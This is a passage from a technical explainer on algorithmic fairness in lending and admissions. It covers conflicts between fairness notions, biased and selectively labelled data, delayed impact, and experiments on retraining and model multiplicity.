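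The argument fails if changing someone's race would shift their score by a fixed amount, as the additive law-school equations assume. If the shift were 6 points, a college could be counterfactually fair by admitting applicants above 40 in group A and above 34 in group B. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. If they are right, exact counterfactual fairness is achievable mainly under an assumption that is probably false. Adding a feature that race does not affect, such as age, would not help much either, because the college could then satisfy the rule only by admitting people on the basis of age.

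Their general theorem is that policies satisfying most of these notions are Pareto dominated for almost every possible population of applicants. To avoid a dominated policy, a college must admit the applicants with the best prospects within each group, which means setting one threshold per group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one threshold determines the other. Suppose the college must also equalise the two groups' admission rates, both among applicants who would graduate if admitted and among those who would not. It then has two conditions to meet and one threshold to adjust, so it can meet both only by coincidence. The same reasoning applies to ordinary equalized odds, so this weakness is not limited to causal notions.

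The theorem applies only to exact fairness and gives no estimate of how much a college would lose. In the simulation, that loss varied considerably between notions. The theorem also relies on judging policies only by their results. Someone who believes that race should never affect a person's chances, whatever the consequences, need not accept that standard, though they would have to defend the lottery. Silva points out that counterfactual fairness was designed for predictions, and that a college making decisions can combine fair predictions with other aims, such as a minimum intake of students from a particular background.

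Nilforoshan and colleagues would instead put the value of diversity directly into the college's objective and use causal reasoning to estimate what each policy would achieve. That requires the college to state how many graduates it would give up for a more diverse class. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) keeps a fairness test but bases it on the causal effect of decisions on people's lives. Using the same admission model, it finds a range of undominated policies that satisfy this test perfectly.

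## Theorems: which notions conflict, and what each does with biased data

The made-up lender in the first section approved 90% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in both groups, but its approved applicants from group B were over three times as likely to default as those from the other group. It could have closed that gap while keeping its error rates equal only if it had stopped lending to defaulters. Several notions of fairness contradict one another whenever base rates differ, and the proofs are only a few lines of arithmetic.

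### Precision against error rates

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The lender approves (true positive rate) × *pN* people who will repay. For each of them, it also approves (1 − precision)/precision people who will default. Dividing the approved defaulters by all (1 − *p*)*N* defaulters in the group gives

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate.

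In the loan table, the false positive rate is 4 × 40/720 × 0.9 = 20% for group A and 1 × 100/450 × 0.9 = 20% for group B. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so if the base rates differ and the lender equalises precision and true positive rates, the false positive rates must differ. For example, if the lender made group B's loans as safe as group A's while still approving 90% of B's good borrowers, B's false positive rate would be 5%, against 20% for A. The only useful exception is a lender that never approves a defaulter, because both false positive rates are then zero.

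Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, the reoffending score. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. Both sides could be right about the figures, because the two groups reoffended at different rates. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years, which is the "positive" outcome here. At equal precision, the ratio of false to true positive rates therefore has to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

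The designer of such a score can still choose which rate to leave unequal. Chouldechova calculates that if the score had the same precision (59%) and false positive rate for Black defendants as for White defendants, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for instance by using a separate threshold for each group.

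Statistical parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's approval rate is *p* × (true positive rate) + (1 − *p*) × (false positive rate), so if the error rates are equal,

gap in approval rates = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

For the lender, the gap is 30 points × 0.7 = 21 points, the difference between 76% and 55%. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or the decisions are unrelated to repayment. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) therefore recommends comparing base rates before imposing statistical parity.

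### Calibration against balance

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove the corresponding result for scores. Their first condition is strict calibration. For example, 90% of the people in each group who score 90% must have the outcome. The other two are balance conditions, which require the groups to have the same average score among people who have the outcome and among people who don't. All three conditions can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

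To see why, let *x* be the average score of people in a group who would default and *y* the average score of those who would repay. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate:

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*.

The two-score lender satisfies this, with 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 85% = 80% in group A and 0.5 × 42% + 0.5 × 58% = 50% in group B. Balance would require the same *x* and *y* in both groups. But unless *y* is 1, the equation can be rearranged as

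*x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the left side would then be the same for both groups while the right side differs. The only remaining solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction.

The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to loan officers as much as to software. An approximate version shows that scores can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The conflict matters less when the base rates are closer. If good borrowers have an average score of 80% in both groups and the base rates are 50% and 48%, the equation gives defaulters average scores of 20% and 18.5%, a difference few people would worry about.

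Predictions in lending and admission are far from perfect, because repayment and grades depend partly on events after the decision. Face recognition can come closer, because whether two photographs show the same person is already settled when the system compares them. Better technology can therefore reduce both kinds of error in every group.

These theorems take the recorded outcomes as given. Chouldechova warns that the COMPAS data record only detected reoffending, and cites national figures that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If offenders from one group are more likely to be caught, part of the gap in recorded base rates comes from measurement error, and so does part of the apparent conflict.

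### Which measures survive errors in the labels

Suppose the records wrongly show a random fifth of group B's 500 good borrowers as defaulters, and the lender's decisions stay the same. The lender approved 360 of the 400 still recorded as good, so the measured true positive rate is 90%, the same as the real one. Random errors remove approved and rejected people from the count of good borrowers in the same proportion, so the rate does not change. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* proves this in general.

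The other measures change. The records now contain 600 apparent defaulters, 190 of whom the lender approved, so group B's measured false positive rate rises from 20% to 31.7%. Its measured precision falls from 81.8% to 65.5%. The model also looks miscalibrated, because people with a 90% chance of repaying are recorded as repaying 72% of the time. Recalibrating the model to these records would replace correct scores with wrong ones.

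The result depends on the errors being random among a group's good borrowers. In an earlier example, the measured true positive rate was 90% but the real one was 67.5%, because the errors fell on exactly the people the lender refused. The result also depends on no defaulters being recorded as good borrowers. If a tenth of the people recorded as good borrowers had defaulted, the measured rate would combine the rates for good borrowers and defaulters: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%.

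### Recovering the best rule from biased records

A fairness constraint usually reduces accuracy when the labels are right, but *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that it can increase accuracy when the labels are wrong, so even a lender that cares only about accuracy can benefit from one. Suppose a lender has 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, and half of each group have strong files and half have weak ones. In both groups, 80% of people with strong files repay and 80% of people with weak files default, so the most accurate rule is to approve only those with strong files. But the records wrongly list as defaulters half of the group B borrowers who repaid, so only 40 of the group's 100 applicants with strong files appear to have repaid.

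| Rule | Equal opportunity in the records? | Errors according to the records | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve strong files in A, nobody in B | No | 210 | 260 |
| Approve strong files in both groups | Yes | 230 | 200 |
| Approve nobody | Yes | 450 | 500 |
| Approve everybody | Yes | 550 | 500 |

Ordinary training picks the first rule, which refuses everyone in group B, because it has the fewest recorded errors. Equal opportunity excludes this rule, since a lender that refuses everyone in group B would also have to refuse everyone in group A. That would add many recorded errors, because A is large and its records are accurate. Of the rules that remain, the one with the fewest recorded errors is also the most accurate on the true outcomes.

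In the general version, *r* is group B's share of the population, and η is the share of people whose outcome goes against the best rule's prediction. The training data keep a fraction β₊ of group B's good outcomes and β₋ of its bad ones, and then record a fraction ν of the remaining good outcomes as bad. Training under equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

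and

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

The first condition ensures that the best rule has fewer recorded errors than approving nobody, and the second ensures that it has fewer than approving everybody. In the example, they come to 0.44 and 0.64. Multiplying 0.44 by the 500 strong files and 0.64 by the 500 weak files gives 220 and 320, which are the differences between the table's error counts.

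If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below a third, both conditions hold as long as some of B's examples are present and correct. They can fail when B is large and outcomes are hard to predict. For example, if B is half the population, η is 0.4 and half of B's good outcomes are recorded as bad, the first expression is −0.1, and the constrained model rejects everyone in both groups.

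Other remedies are less robust. Equalized odds recovers the best rule when good examples are missing, but not when they are mislabeled. In the example, the best rule has a recorded false positive rate of 20% in A and 40% in B, which violates equalized odds. Giving more weight to group B's good examples handles either problem alone but can fail when both occur. Suppose 100 of 400 people in B would repay, as in A, but the data omit two-thirds of the defaulters and mislabel half of the repayers. Then 50 of the 200 people on record are marked as repaying, which is the correct 25%, so a developer comparing the groups would see no reason to reweight the data.

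Blum and Stangl also rule out statistical parity, which fails when the data omit good examples from B. Ruling it out seems too pessimistic when the only bias is misrecorded labels. Approval rates don't depend on labels, and in the example the best rule approves half of each group and has the fewest recorded errors of any rule that satisfies parity. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* proves a recovery result for statistical parity. It also extends the equal opportunity result, up to a limit, to populations in which some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others'.

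Blum and Stangl avoid the impossibility theorems through their most restrictive assumption, that both groups have the same true base rate and are equally predictable. If the true base rates differ, the most accurate rule will usually violate equal opportunity, and a developer who imposes equal opportunity then cannot recover that rule. The errors in the data must also be random among people with the same outcome, which they are not when a loan officer approves applicants after reading their files.

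### Correcting for fairness on a selected sample

*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) studies what happens when past decisions determined who is in the training data. Suppose that each group has 400 people who would repay, 100 at each of the scores 60, 70, 80 and 90. The scores are accurate. In the past, the lender gave loans to all of these people in group A, but in group B only to those who scored at least 80. A developer now wants equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of 50% in both groups.

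In group A, a threshold of 80 approves 200 of the 400 recorded repayers. In group B, the records contain only 200 repayers, all with high scores, so the developer needs a threshold of 90 to approve half of them. The recorded approval rate among repayers is 50% in both groups, but B actually has 400 repayers, so its real rate is 100 out of 400, or 25%. A threshold of 80 for both groups would have been fair by this standard, so raising it for B created the unfairness.

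Kallus and Zhou prove that this happens whenever past selection made a group's known good borrowers look stronger than its good borrowers as a whole, and did so more than in the other group. They simulated 100,000 loan applicants with two features, the number of bank accounts and the number of late payments. When a developer equalised the groups' measured true positive rates at any level from 58% to 95%, the disadvantaged group's real rate was lower.

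They also trained a model on New York's stop-and-frisk records to predict who was carrying a weapon, and adjusted it to target 11% of the innocent people of each race in the records. They estimated that, across the city's whole population, it would have targeted 11% of innocent White people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of White Hispanic people. No police force used this model, and the estimates assume that race and precinct account for the main differences between people the police stopped and everyone else.

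This result is consistent with Rambachan and Roth's finding that selective labels can reverse past prejudice, because reversal requires an officer who knows something that isn't in the file. In Kallus and Zhou's simulation, the past lender relied on recorded features, so the scores are right and the error arises when the developer sets the thresholds.

Their remedy is to weight each recorded person by the inverse of that person's chance of being in the data, so that a borrower who had a one in four chance of approval counts as four applicants. The developer needs the files of rejected applicants to estimate those chances, and must assume that nothing outside the files affected both approval and repayment. Even then, weighting can't help if some applicants had no chance of approval. In the example, there are no borrowers from group B with a score of 60 or 70 to weight.

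### What selective labels allow anyone to infer

Without assumptions about whether rejected applicants would have repaid, the lender's records allow a wide range of true positive rates. In the loan table, the lender approved 450 people in group B who repaid and rejected 450 others. Group B's true positive rate is 50% if all of the rejected people would have repaid and 100% if none would have. The same reasoning gives a range of 75% to 100% for group A. Group B's rate could therefore be anywhere from 50 percentage points lower than group A's to 25 points higher.

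Valdrighi and colleagues (2026) try to draw firmer conclusions for a lender that fills in missing outcomes with predictions. They prove that if the gap in base rates is at most 5 points in the completed records, and the predictions add an error of at most 5 points, then the real gap is at most 10. To bound the prediction error, they use past borrowers and give more weight to those who resemble the people now being rejected. This again requires that the lender once approved some people like those it now rejects.

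Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether an alternative rule exists that is less discriminatory and works as well, a question that matters in US discrimination law. They measure fairness by statistical parity, which needs no labels, and accuracy by the share of wrong decisions. Their method tests whether there are any values of the missing outcomes for which no alternative improves on the current rule. If there are none, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the rejected applicants would have done. A court might therefore be able to conclude, without knowing how unfair the existing rule was, that a lender should have used a better one. The October 2026 draft contains the theory, and applications to real data are still in preparation.

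### Two assumptions about group differences

The results above lead to different advice partly because they rest on different assumptions about the data. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) makes these assumptions explicit. It separates the qualities a decision should be based on, such as ability and diligence, from the measurements used in their place, such as test scores and grades.

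One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are accurate enough to compare any two people correctly, so observed differences between groups are real. A college that treats applicants with similar records similarly then also treats similarly able applicants similarly. The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities, so observed differences come from unequal measurement or treatment. A college can then avoid discrimination by giving each group the same distribution of decisions.

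Applying a method under the wrong assumption causes harm. If the groups differ in preparation, equal admission rates put the better-prepared group at a disadvantage. If the test understates one group's ability, treating similar scores alike preserves the error. A college cannot tell from the scores alone which is true, because either could produce the same 10-mark gap, so it needs outside evidence. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, a US admission test, worked differently for African-American students. Such findings are a reason not to take the scores at face value, but they don't prove that the groups are equally prepared, since the test could be biased and preparation unequal at the same time.

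The choice is also partly moral. A college that wants the applicants who have achieved most by the age of 18 may treat a gap caused by poor schools as relevant to admission. Another college may want to select for potential at birth, or to offset differences in social class, and so treat the groups as equal even if their current preparation differs. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, who asks at what point in life society should level the playing field and begin holding people responsible for their choices.

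Blum and Stangl's theorem requires equal base rates, so it fits the second assumption. The impossibility theorems matter most under the first. If the true base rates are equal and the recorded gap is an error, a model could in principle satisfy all the notions at once, although nobody could confirm this from the records.

### The case against equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to error-rate parity even when the labels are correct. Their reason is infra-marginality, which gave the two-score lender unequal error rates under a single standard. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Brian Hedden that makes a similar point without any suspicion of prejudice. People in two rooms each have a coin, and an algorithm that knows every coin's exact chance of landing heads predicts how each will land. If the algorithm uses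 the same threshold in both rooms, its error rates will often differ between them.

If the coins in the two rooms had the same mix of chances as the two-score lender's groups, the algorithm would correctly predict 90% of the heads in one room and 36% in the other. It is hard to see how this difference would wrong anyone in the second room.

A group's error rates can also change without any change in how its members are treated. If 500 more people from group B, all certain to default, applied to the first lender and it refused them all, B's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 10% without any benefit to the earlier applicants.

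One reply is that unequal errors matter because of what follows from them. Chouldechova considers a court that gives everyone with a high-risk rating a sentence of *t*<sub>max</sub> and everyone else *t*<sub>min</sub>. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference between Black and White sentences is

(*t*<sub>max</sub> − *t*<sub>min</sub>) × (Black false positive rate − White false positive rate).

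She also found that the gap remained after accounting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants. This shows a burden on Black defendants who did not reoffend, but it doesn't show that the score is biased. A court may have reason to reduce that burden even if the score is accurate.

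Hardt and colleagues reply that equal opportunity gives a lender a reason to look for better information. That reply doesn't apply to Hedden's rooms, because the algorithm there already has each coin's exact chance of landing heads.

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend accurate risk estimates with one threshold for everyone, but a developer can check accuracy only against the records. If the records randomly misstate one group's good outcomes, the estimates will be wrong too, while equal opportunity is unaffected and may even correct the error. If the labels are right but past lenders selected the sample, as in Kallus and Zhou's example, one threshold on the original scores is fair and correcting for equal opportunity does harm. The choice between a single threshold and equal opportunity should depend on which defect the data are more likely to have. College admission data often have doubtful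 labels, and lending data usually have fairly reliable labels for a selected group of people.

### When parity harms the group it is meant to help

None of the notions so far considers what happens to borrowers after the lender's decision. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) show that both statistical parity and equal opportunity can leave a disadvantaged group worse off in cases where a lender that only maximised profit would not have harmed it.

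Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A lender that earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default needs a chance of at least 80% to avoid an expected loss, so on average its loans benefit the people who receive them.

Suppose the two-score lender now serves 10,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, with the same mix of scores as before. Without a fairness rule, it approves the 200 people in B with a 90% chance of repaying. Their scores rise by an average of 52.5 points, which raises group B's average by 10.5. Under statistical parity, the lender could cut A's approval rate to B's 20% or raise B's to A's 80%. It raises B's because each percentage point of approvals between those levels earns 50 units in A and loses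 only 20 in B. This means approving another 600 people in B with a 40% chance of repaying, whose scores fall by an average of 60 points. Overall, group B's average score falls by 25.5 points.

Equal opportunity does slightly worse here. To match A's true positive rate of 90%, the lender approves 675 of B's low scorers instead of 600, and the group's average falls by 30 points.

Parity helps if the additional borrowers have a chance of repayment between two-thirds and 80%, because they would gain from the loans even though the lender would lose money on them. If the remaining 800 people in group B had a 70% chance instead of 40%, each extra loan would raise the borrower's expected score by 7.5 points. Whether parity helps or harms therefore depends on how low a chance of repayment the lender has to accept, which depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on their members' finances.

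Whether a fairness constraint helps the disadvantaged group also depends on whether the lender's scores are accurate. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* finds that fairness constraints help in a wider range of cases when the lender underestimates that group's chance of repaying. If the people with a score of 40% really had a 75% chance of repaying, the extra loans that seemed harmful would raise their credit scores by about 19 points on average.

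## Experiments that put known bias into training data or retrain the same model many times

Blum and Stangl proved that a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate when its training labels are wrong. A lender that imposes such a constraint can't check whether accuracy has improved, because it has only the faulty records to test against. Researchers can check by adding the bias themselves. They start with data they generated from a formula, or with real records whose labels they treat as true. They then add a known amount of bias, train a model on the biased data as a lender would, and compare its predictions with both the biased labels and the true ones. By increasing the bias, they can measure how the harm grows and whether a correction still offsets it.

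Studies of real decisions usually lack true labels. Liu, Lee and Lim (2024), in *Understanding Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning Models*, trained models on the files of 870 university applicants. On final offers, the two best models scored 75% and 78% for treating similar applicants alike, compared with 60% for the admissions staff. But the labels were the staff's own decisions, so the study cannot show whether the models or the staff selected better students.

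Researchers who inject bias into data tend to choose simple forms of it, such as a fixed penalty for everyone in a group or a random change of some good outcomes to bad ones. A real loan officer might be harsh only on women who ask for large loans, and might also lend to fewer of them. A correction that works on simulated errors may therefore fail on real ones.

### A bank with biased repayment records

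One chapter of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Joachim Baumann's doctoral thesis, is a set of such experiments that Baumann ran with four researchers at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In their lending example, each of 100,000 simulated applicants has an income *R* and lives in a district *Q*. These determine the applicant's creditworthiness,

*S* = *R* − 2*Q* + noise,

and applicants whose *S* is above a cut-off near the average are good borrowers. Half of the applicants are women, and neither income nor district depends on sex.

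Baumann and colleagues added bias to the label in two ways. Under historical bias, women repay less often as a result of structural discrimination, so *S* is lower by β for every woman. Under measurement bias, women are just as creditworthy as men, but the bank records *S* − β plus some extra noise instead of *S*. This could happen if clerks were more lenient with men who missed a deadline. The penalty β ranged from 0 to 9, and *S* has a standard deviation of about 5, so the largest penalty was nearly two standard deviations.

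They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on two-thirds of the applicants and tested it on the rest. Without bias, it classified 86% of the test applicants correctly, and its approval and error rates were the same for both sexes. Under historical bias, the gaps between the sexes grew with β. Enforcing statistical parity closed the gap in approvals, but accuracy fell further as β grew. Enforcing equal opportunity reduced accuracy only slightly but widened the gap in precision.

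Measurement bias was harder to deal with. The model's accuracy on the true labels fell steadily as β increased. Its scores stayed calibrated to the bank's records but fell further below the true repayment rate for women. Adjusting the thresholds to equalise true positive rates, false positive rates or precision did not help, because each adjustment used the faulty records. A developer who checked the adjusted model against those records would have wrongly judged it fair and accurate.

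Equal opportunity can still work when errors in a group's good outcomes are random, but these errors aren't. The penalty mostly mislabels good borrowers as defaulters when their *S* was only a little above the cut-off. The women still recorded as good borrowers are therefore the strongest ones, which makes the true positive rate look too high.

Only blindness and statistical parity removed the measurement bias, and both depended on convenient features of the simulation. Parity worked because the penalty was the same for every woman. The ranking among women was therefore intact, and a lower threshold for women could undo the penalty. Because men and women were equally creditworthy, the threshold that equalised approval rates was also the one that undid the penalty. Baumann and colleagues then made the clerks stricter with women on below-median incomes and more lenient with other women. Parity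 still equalised approval rates but barely improved the other measures, because the women were now ranked wrongly in the records.

Blindness continued to work in that version, since nothing in an applicant's income or district revealed her sex. Real loan files contain proxies, and a blind model could use them to reproduce the clerks' bias. The thesis also simulates college admission, where the bias affects a test score instead of the label, and there blindness did nothing or made matters worse:

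| Simulated bias | Model that receives group membership | Blind model | Statistical parity enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans: women repay less often | Unequal approvals and errors | Equal approvals | Equal approvals, lower accuracy |
| Loans: records understate women's repayment | Unequal approvals and errors | Fair on every measure | Fair on every measure if all women lose the same amount |
| Admission: one group is less well prepared | Unequal admissions and errors | No improvement | Equal admissions, lower accuracy |
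| Admission: the test understates one group's ability | Fair on every measure | Unfair on every measure, lower accuracy | Fair on every measure |

The last row supports Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that a model may need to know group membership to correct for a biased feature.

A bank could not tell from its own records which of the first two rows applied to it. It would need outside evidence, such as an audit of how its clerks treat late payments, before choosing a remedy.

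Baumann and colleagues also removed members of one group at random, leaving at most one for every hundred members of the other. This had no effect on accuracy or fairness until hardly anyone in that group was left. In this simulation the features predict the outcome the same way for both groups, so a model fitted to the majority also works for the minority, unlike in the earlier example with a single weight *w*.

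### Accuracy judged against the true labels

Many papers report that making a model fairer makes it less accurate, usually after testing the model on labels from the same source as the training data. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) asked whether this trade-off would remain when models were tested on true labels. They generated some synthetic datasets. For others, they took the COMPAS records, treated the reoffending labels as correct, and corrupted them at a chosen rate.

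They compared an ordinary classifier with three that aimed for statistical parity. One had a penalty for unequal selection rates in the training data. Another used reweighing, which gives some training examples more weight so that group and label are no longer related. The third, their own method, was semi-supervised, meaning that it also learned from people with no labels. It added to the usual loss the term

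η × (average score of protected group − average score of other group)²,

calculated over the unlabelled people, where η sets the strength of the penalty. This is possible because statistical parity doesn't depend on labels.

On the biased labels, the classifiers with the most equal selection rates were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary one, as earlier papers had found. On the true labels, the same classifiers were more accurate, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias. (The measure of accuracy was F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate.)

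This result follows partly from the design of the experiments, most of which used true labels with equal base rates across groups. Wick and colleagues admit that this can look like begging the question. They answer that a classifier that decides at random also satisfies parity, so the design did not guarantee that fairer models would be more accurate. They also tested the models on COMPAS data in which the groups' true labels did differ. Enforcing parity on these data reduced accuracy when label bias was low and improved it only once label bias was high. Enforcing parity therefore reduces accuracy if the recorded gap between groups is mostly genuine, but improves it if the gap is mostly error.

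In another experiment, Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20% and removed people with good outcomes from the protected group's training data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to the protected group, while the penalty and reweighing overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. For example, suppose half of each group is qualified, but only a quarter of the protected group's training examples are. To select 50% of those examples, a model has to accept all the qualified people and a third of the unqualified ones. Among real applicants, the same rule selects 50% + 1/3 × 50% = 67% of the protected group. The semi-supervised method avoided this error because its unlabelled data was a representative sample of the population, and it was also more accurate than the ordinary classifier.

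*How to be fair?* proves a related point, that a developer can correctly measure a model's departure from statistical parity on data with biased labels but not on a biased sample. However, it interprets Wick and colleagues' results on reweighing differently, as showing that reweighing corrects selection bias but not label bias. The disagreement may arise because the selection experiment contained both kinds of bias, and Blum and Stangl had shown that reweighting can fail in that case.

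In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one reviewer objected that the method assumes the unlabelled data are fair and that it isn't obvious how anyone would collect such data. This is a serious problem in lending, where a bank's applicant data leave out people who didn't apply because they expected to be refused. The reviewer also complained that all the data were synthetic. The published paper uses real COMPAS records but simulates the errors in their labels.

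Researchers don't need to simulate errors when a dataset has both a biased and an unbiased label for the same people. *ABCFair* (2024) trains several fairness methods on the biased labels of one such dataset, about school performance, and tests them on both kinds of label. The usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness appeared on the biased labels, but accuracy rose with fairness on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a developer who compared methods only on biased labels, as is usual, would have picked a poor one. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that the reversal doesn't appear only when errors are simulated.

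### Learning to lend when rejected applicants' outcomes stay hidden

The experiments described so far train a model once. Valdrighi and colleagues instead simulated lenders that keep learning from their own decisions, which also change applicants' credit scores. The semi-synthetic simulation starts from real credit scores, grouped into levels from 1 to 10, and then follows simple invented rules. A borrower who repays moves up a level, one who defaults moves down, and a rejected applicant stays at the same level. The lender gains 0.2 units from each repaid loan and loses 0.8 from each default, the same ratio as for the made-up lender in earlier sections.

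Each lender used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which decisions bring the highest reward over time. The simulator knows whether every applicant would repay, so the researchers could measure the true gap between the groups' true positive rates, which they wanted to keep within 5 percentage points. Each lender started with 1,000 units and, after training, made 10,000 decisions:

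| Learning method | What it uses to judge fairness | True gap (points) | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Nothing, it only maximises reward | 38 | 1,625 |
| POCAR | Outcomes of approved applicants | 37 | 1,627 |
| FOCOPS | Outcomes of approved applicants | 41 | 1,627 |
| ELBERT | Outcomes of approved applicants | 30 | 1,630 |
| POCAR with full information | Everyone's true outcomes | 5 | 1,157 |
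| SELLF, the new method | Known outcomes, and predictions for the rest | 3 | 1,246 |

The three methods that judged fairness by approved applicants did little or nothing to reduce the gap, because the true positive rate among approved people is always 100%. SELLF predicts the missing outcomes and also discourages the lender from rejecting kinds of people it has rarely approved before, because its predictions for them would be unreliable. It matched the learner that could see every outcome and ended with more money. (The paper's text gives both gaps as 5 points.)

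That learner is an existing algorithm supplied with better information, so it isn't an upper limit on what is achievable. A more useful comparison is with PPO, the lender that ignored fairness, which gained 625 units to SELLF's 246. Near-equal true positive rates therefore cost about 60% of the profit. A variant of SELLF that refused everyone with less than a 25% chance of approval kept the gap at 5 points and gained 326. This variant is more realistic, because few banks would lend to people they consider hopeless in order to learn from the result.

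SELLF did less well in a simulation based on ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam. In the simulation, a college-preparation programme chooses students, and being chosen raises a student's chance of passing the next exam. The aim was to bring the groups' pass rates within 5 percentage points of each other, but no method did. SELLF and the fully informed learner both left a gap of 12 points, and the others left 14 to 18. Pass rates depended mainly on where students started, which the programme's choices could change only slowly.

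The researchers wrote the formulas that determine the true outcomes in these simulations, and a default lowers a borrower's score by one level regardless of loan size. The results are good evidence that ignoring rejected applicants can hide a large disparity, but weak evidence about how much correcting it would cost a real bank.

### Retraining the same model thousands of times

Even without added bias, training a model twice on the same data can produce two models with about the same accuracy that approve different people. This happens because training involves random choices, such as which records to hold back for testing and the order in which the program processes the rest. Model multiplicity is the existence of many models with similar accuracy but different behaviour. A lender might use it to find a less discriminatory algorithm, one that serves its business equally well with a smaller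 gap between groups.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much models vary in this way. They used logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees on three US datasets, which covered income, employment and mortgages. For each combination of dataset and method, they drew 3,000 records, trained 5,000 models on random parts of them, and repeated this with 45 different draws. They then used the complete dataset to calculate each model's accuracy and the gap in its selection rates between White people and everyone else.

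The gap often varied by about 20 percentage points between the most and least discriminatory models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. Choosing the model with the smallest gap would therefore normally have reduced accuracy only slightly. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where the forest with the smallest gap might be about 5 points less accurate. A lender can limit this loss by setting a minimum accuracy and discarding any model below it before comparing gaps.

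A lender probably won't find the full 20 points, because that range covers models from 45 different samples and a lender has only one. Hays and colleagues also point out that credit companies often train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, which would probably make the models more alike. They repeated the experiment with Fairlearn, a software package that limits the gap during training. The gaps were smaller overall but still varied substantially, so retraining can add to the benefit of such a constraint.

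### When to stop searching

A lender could go on retraining forever, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule, which a firm could also use to defend itself against a legal claim that it had ignored a less discriminatory alternative. The lender first decides how much an extra model must reduce the gap, on average, to be worth the cost of training it. If the smallest gap so far is *u*, the expected benefit of one more model is

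P(next model has a smaller gap) × average reduction if it does.

The lender knows neither quantity, but it can put a ceiling on both. The reduction can't exceed *u*, because the gap can't fall below zero. For the probability, Hays and colleagues prove that after *t* models it is at most

1 − ((*t* − 1)/0.05 + 1)<sup>−1/(*t* − 1)</sup>,

with 95% confidence that this holds at every step of the search. The lender stops when the product of the two ceilings falls below its chosen minimum.

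After 100 models, the formula puts a ceiling of 7.4% on the chance that the next model will beat them all. Before any training, the chance that the 101st model will beat the first 100 is about 1%. The ceiling is higher because it allows for an unlucky start and for a lender that looks at its results before deciding whether to continue. If the smallest gap so far is 10 points, another model would reduce it on average by at most 0.74 points after 100 models and 0.1 points after about 1,000. A lender that required an average reduction of at least 0.1 points would stop after about 1,000 models.

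In the experiments, the true benefit of training another model fell much sooner, to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models and in several cases after fewer than 10. Under the rule, the lender typically trained tens of models more than necessary, and even more with logistic regression or the mortgage data. This hardly matters for small models, since Hays and colleagues trained about 4 million of them for an estimated $165 of computing time. The rule also has to allow for luck, because the model with the smallest gap on a few hundred test cases will usually have a larger gap among all applicants. The guarantee relies on an assumption about how the effect of luck changes as the lender trains more models.

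The rule covers only searches that repeat a fixed training procedure. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend that lenders begin by comparing different kinds of model, which they consider to take fewer resources than fine-tuning one kind. They also report earlier work on mortgage models in which a training method called distribution matching reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% without reducing accuracy.

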